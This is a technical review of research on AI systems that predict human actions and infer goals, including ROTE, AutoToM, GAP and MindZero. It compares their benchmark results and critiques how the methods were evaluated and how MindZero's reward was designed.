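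The main test used a grid world called Construction, where agents carry coloured blocks and follow one of ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling clockwise. ROTE usually worked from 20 observed steps. Jha and colleagues compared it with behaviour cloning (a network trained to imitate 900 recorded runs), AutoToM, and a language model that predicted the next action directly. ROTE predicted both the next action and the next several actions significantly more accurately than all three. It was also the most accurate when the same agent moved to a new map and ROTE reused its programs from the old one.

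Ten people then acted out the scripts, and 25 others tried to predict what they would do. ROTE again beat the three baselines and predicted the next action about as accurately as the human judges. In Partnr, a household simulator, ROTE was best at predicting which of 19 high-level actions a simulated agent would choose next. ROTE's first prediction is slow because it has to write the programs, but running them again takes almost no computation. A prompted model has to generate new text for every step, so ROTE is more efficient over longer predictions.

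The test suits ROTE because ROTE assumes that agents follow short programs, and even the people in the test were acting out scripts. Human judges remained much better at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The language models were also small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM does badly with backbones of that size. The experiment supports programs as a computationally efficient way to describe routines, but it provides little evidence about how ROTE would compare with a strong reasoning model.

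Predicting actions is also less useful to a helper than knowing goals. If Ana always goes to the cupboard in the morning, ROTE could predict that she will do so today. But a helper couldn't infer from that prediction that she wants a mug, or that somebody should tell her it is in the dishwasher.

### Online Watch-And-Help

In Online Watch-And-Help, a set of tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, a helper has to infer a simulated person's goal and act on it. The person sets the table, puts food in the fridge, prepares a meal or loads the dishwasher. The helper knows these are the four kinds of task, but not which objects the person wants, how many, or where they should go. The rules that generate the goals allow around 600 combinations.

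Zhang and colleagues adapted AutoToM to infer goals while the person is still acting. It keeps up to 20 hypotheses. After each action, it estimates how likely that action is under each hypothesis, updates their weights by Bayes' rule, drops those below 10% and proposes new ones to replace them. This is a particle method, also called sequential Monte Carlo. A separate planner then chooses what the helper does, taking the uncertainty into account. In the paper's illustration, the helper does nothing while the leading hypothesis has a probability of about a third. When the hypothesis "a plate and a fork on the table" reaches 0.81, the helper fetches the fork.

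Over 20 episodes, five per task type, AutoToM produced an average speedup of 27.7%. With the same planner, GPT-4o produced 6.8% and a randomly chosen goal 6.3%, though GPT-4o's help was more consistent than random help. A task that takes 100 steps without help would take about 78 with AutoToM and 94 with GPT-4o.

GPT-4o may have done badly partly because it had no memory of earlier steps. At every step it proposed 20 new hypotheses from the current state and action, whereas AutoToM kept its surviving hypotheses and their weights from one step to the next. In a fairer control, GPT-4o would see everything the person had done so far.

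Leaving out reasoning models made practical sense because they took more than a minute per step, and Ana would have found the mug by then. But speedup is measured in simulated steps, not seconds, so AutoToM's 27.7% speedup doesn't account for its own thinking time either. Testing reasoning models would still have shown whether they infer the goal better without a time limit.

### People who react to the help

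When a robot gives the wrong help, the user has to deal with it, but researchers often score household robots against a fixed record of what someone did, as if the robot's actions changed nothing. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) report that two earlier methods scored 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1 on such a record, using a measure that rewards useful actions and penalises wrong or missing ones. They then had a language model play the user, who could accept a robot's action, undo it or move the object somewhere else, and the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002.

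They also tested a robot that simply prompted GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, to predict where the user would put things next. With a scripted user who did not respond to the robot's actions, it reduced the user's actions by 19.5%. With a user who adapted to the robot, it increased them by 174.5%. Their system, GAP, reduced the adapting user's actions by 17.7%. GAP uses GPT-4o-mini to label goals in past behaviour, learns how the household usually pursues each goal, and updates its beliefs with a particle method. A robot given the user's exact next actions achieved a 44.4% reduction.

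GAP's lead can't be attributed to explicit goal inference alone, because GAP also learns from rejected actions and from weeks of observed routines. It can prepare for goals the user has not yet started on. Such actions made up about a quarter of its total with the adapting user, but they were less precise than help with a current goal (0.53 against 0.62). Patel and Chernova also point out that when there are many possible goals, methods that infer only the current one may identify it too late to help.

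### MindZero

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, try to keep the benefits of inverse planning without running it while the person waits. They train a small language model to read the actions so far and write down several hypotheses with their probabilities in one go. Nobody tells the model the true goals. During training, a separate scorer estimates how likely the observed actions are under each hypothesis, and the model receives a reward for hypotheses that explain them well:

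reward = Σ q × log(prior × likelihood) − Σ q × log q

Here q is the probability the model gives to a hypothesis, and the sums run over all the hypotheses it lists. The last part is the entropy, which AutoToM also uses to measure uncertainty.

Suppose the model lists two hypotheses, and the product of prior and likelihood is 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Bayes' rule gives them posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2. If the model reports those probabilities, its reward is −0.693. If it instead puts all its probability on the first hypothesis, or splits it evenly, the reward is −0.916. The reward is therefore highest when the model reports the posterior, even though it has no precomputed posterior to copy. Finding better hypotheses can also increase the reward. Adding a third with a product of 0.2 would raise the best possible reward to log(0.7) = −0.357.

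The formula has loopholes. The hypothesis "The person wants to move everything to the fridge" makes almost any action with food likely, so it needs a low prior probability. Taken literally, the formula also rewards a model for listing its best hypothesis twice, which would give a reward of −0.223 in the example, so the reward only makes sense if the hypotheses are different.

The training method, GRPO, samples 32 answers to the same input and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In the grid world, a planner scores the answers. In the household tests, Qwen3-235B, a large language model, scores them by estimating both the prior and the likelihood. The household version therefore learns from a language model's estimates of what people are likely to do, similar to the estimates AutoToM uses.

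### Four tests of MindZero

Two of the tests use Construction, the grid world from the ROTE experiments, on maps with eight coloured objects. A simulated person wants to put two of the objects next to each other, so there are 28 possible goals. One test consists of 300 two-option questions about her goal, and in the other, a helper assists her in 20 episodes. The remaining tests are MMToM-QA and household assistance in 16 Online Watch-And-Help episodes.

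The table gives accuracy on the questions and speedup in the assistance tests, both as percentages. The 4B rows use Qwen3-VL-4B, which accepts images, for the grid world and Qwen3-4B for the household. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not allow long reasoning in the assistance tests and did not run AutoToM there, because it was too slow.

| Method | Grid questions | Grid assistance | MMToM-QA | Household assistance |
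|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random goal | – | 0.0 | – | −2.2 |
| Qwen 4B, untrained | 37.7 | 1.4 | 42.8 | 2.3 |
| MindZero, Qwen 4B | 95.0 | 23.0 | 72.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 235B | 39.3 | 1.0 | 54.5 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 50.7 | – | 73.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7 | – | 60.8 | – |
| AutoToM, Qwen 4B | 49.3 | – | 54.7 | – |
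| AutoToM, GPT-5.2 | 57.3 | – | 76.5 | – |
| AutoToM, Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0 | – | 80.2 | – |

MindZero's best score on MMToM-QA was 77.8%, with Llama 3.2 3B. In the household, the speedup was only 4.3% with that model, compared with 17.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.2 3B could not produce hypotheses in the right format, so the researchers first trained it on the output of an untrained Llama 3.1 8B. It seems to have learned that model's poor guesses along with the format.

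In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their predicted goal so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. MindZero had an advantage there because its prompt, unlike those of the large models, included the hint that the person always goes to the nearer object first.

In household assistance, MindZero's speedup fell from 19.1% to 17.0% without the prior, to 10.3% with one hypothesis instead of ten, and to 5.2% without the entropy term. In the example with products of 0.4 and 0.1, removing the entropy term would make the reward −0.916 for certainty in the likelier hypothesis and −1.194 for the correct probabilities. The model would therefore learn to commit to one hypothesis at the first hint, which a helper needs to avoid.

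Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University also did four of the household tasks through a computer interface. The average speedup was 2.6% with help from untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four tasks, including one that took them 47 steps alone and 58 with its help. The difference between MindZero and Gemini was not significant, but a real difference would have been hard to detect with only four tasks. The study shows that MindZero helped real people who could respond to its help.

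### Is it better and cheaper than the hybrids?

MindZero clearly outperforms AutoToM in both accuracy and efficiency when they use the same small backbone. On MMToM-QA, MindZero with Llama 3.2 3B also beat AutoToM with Qwen3-235B by 10 points, with about one ninetieth of the computation. But AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.2%, above every version of MindZero. Zhang, Lu and colleagues claim that MindZero significantly outperforms model-based methods in both accuracy and efficiency, but the household results better fit their more modest conclusion that it is comparable to explicit methods and takes much less computation.

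The grid world comparison is one-sided in another way, because MindZero learned from a planner while AutoToM had to get its likelihoods from a language model given a text version of the map. A stronger baseline would have been a hybrid with a planner, such as CLIPS or LaBToM, because ordinary inverse planning should be quick and accurate with 28 possible goals on a map of 100 squares.

The comparison matters most in household assistance, but AutoToM and MindZero were tested on different episodes there. AutoToM scored 27.7% where random goals gave 6.3%, and MindZero scored 19.1% where random goals gave −2.2%. Each system therefore gained about 21 points over random goals in its own test, so these results can't be used to rank them.

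The MindZero paper measures computation in arithmetic operations, estimated as twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. In household assistance, MindZero with Qwen3-4B used about 201 trillion operations, slightly fewer than the untrained model and less than a fifth as many as Qwen3-235B. A single pass through a small model should be much faster than dozens of calls, but the paper does not report how many seconds a step takes.

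MindZero needs little computation at use because it shifts much of the work to training. For household assistance, the recorded behaviour came to only 20 episodes with 968 steps. But with 32 samples per step and 20 passes through the data, the model produced about 620,000 answers, each with up to ten hypotheses for Qwen3-235B to score. That much training makes sense for a company with thousands of robots in similar homes, but much less for one robot in an unusual kitchen.

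The training data also resemble the tests. For MMToM-QA, the researchers made 4,866 practice examples from the benchmark's own training videos. In the goal examples, they paired an object the person had seen with one she had not. In many of the benchmark's goal questions, like Mary's, the unseen object is the right answer. The model was not given the answers, but if the scorer even slightly favoured the unseen object, the model would learn to choose it. This may be how a model with 3 billion parameters outperformed the much larger model that had scored its practice answers. In household assistance, one of the two test apartments also appeared in the training data.

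It is hard to credit inverse planning for the improvement because none of the rival systems had any training on these tasks. The simulator records every person's true goal, so the researchers could have trained the same small model on those goals as a control. Without that control, the results show that training on the inverse-planning reward works, but not how it compares with ordinary training on labelled goals. A practical advantage of the inverse-planning reward is that researchers could use it with recordings of real homes, where nobody has written down what people wanted.

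MindZero also lacks some advantages of inverse planning. When AutoToM was wrong about Kofi's soup, a user could find and correct the mistaken assumption. MindZero returns probabilities without the likelihoods behind them, so a user can't inspect them in the same way. If the rules change, for instance to make keys reusable, LIRAS can write a new model from the instructions, while MindZero may need retraining.

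Some explicit inference remains, however. For household assistance, Zhang, Lu and colleagues still use a particle method like AutoToM's to carry hypotheses from one step to the next, and a separate planner to decide how to help.

In the same tests, AutoToM also improved newer models, raising GPT-5.2 from 65.0% to 76.5% on MMToM-QA and Gemini 3 Flash from 67.2% to 80.2%. But GPT-5.2 reached 73.5% without AutoToM when it used its own long reasoning. That 3-point difference is small when there is no deadline, but a helper needs an answer before Ana has opened the dishwasher. Nobody has published a comparison of whether the two methods can answer that quickly.
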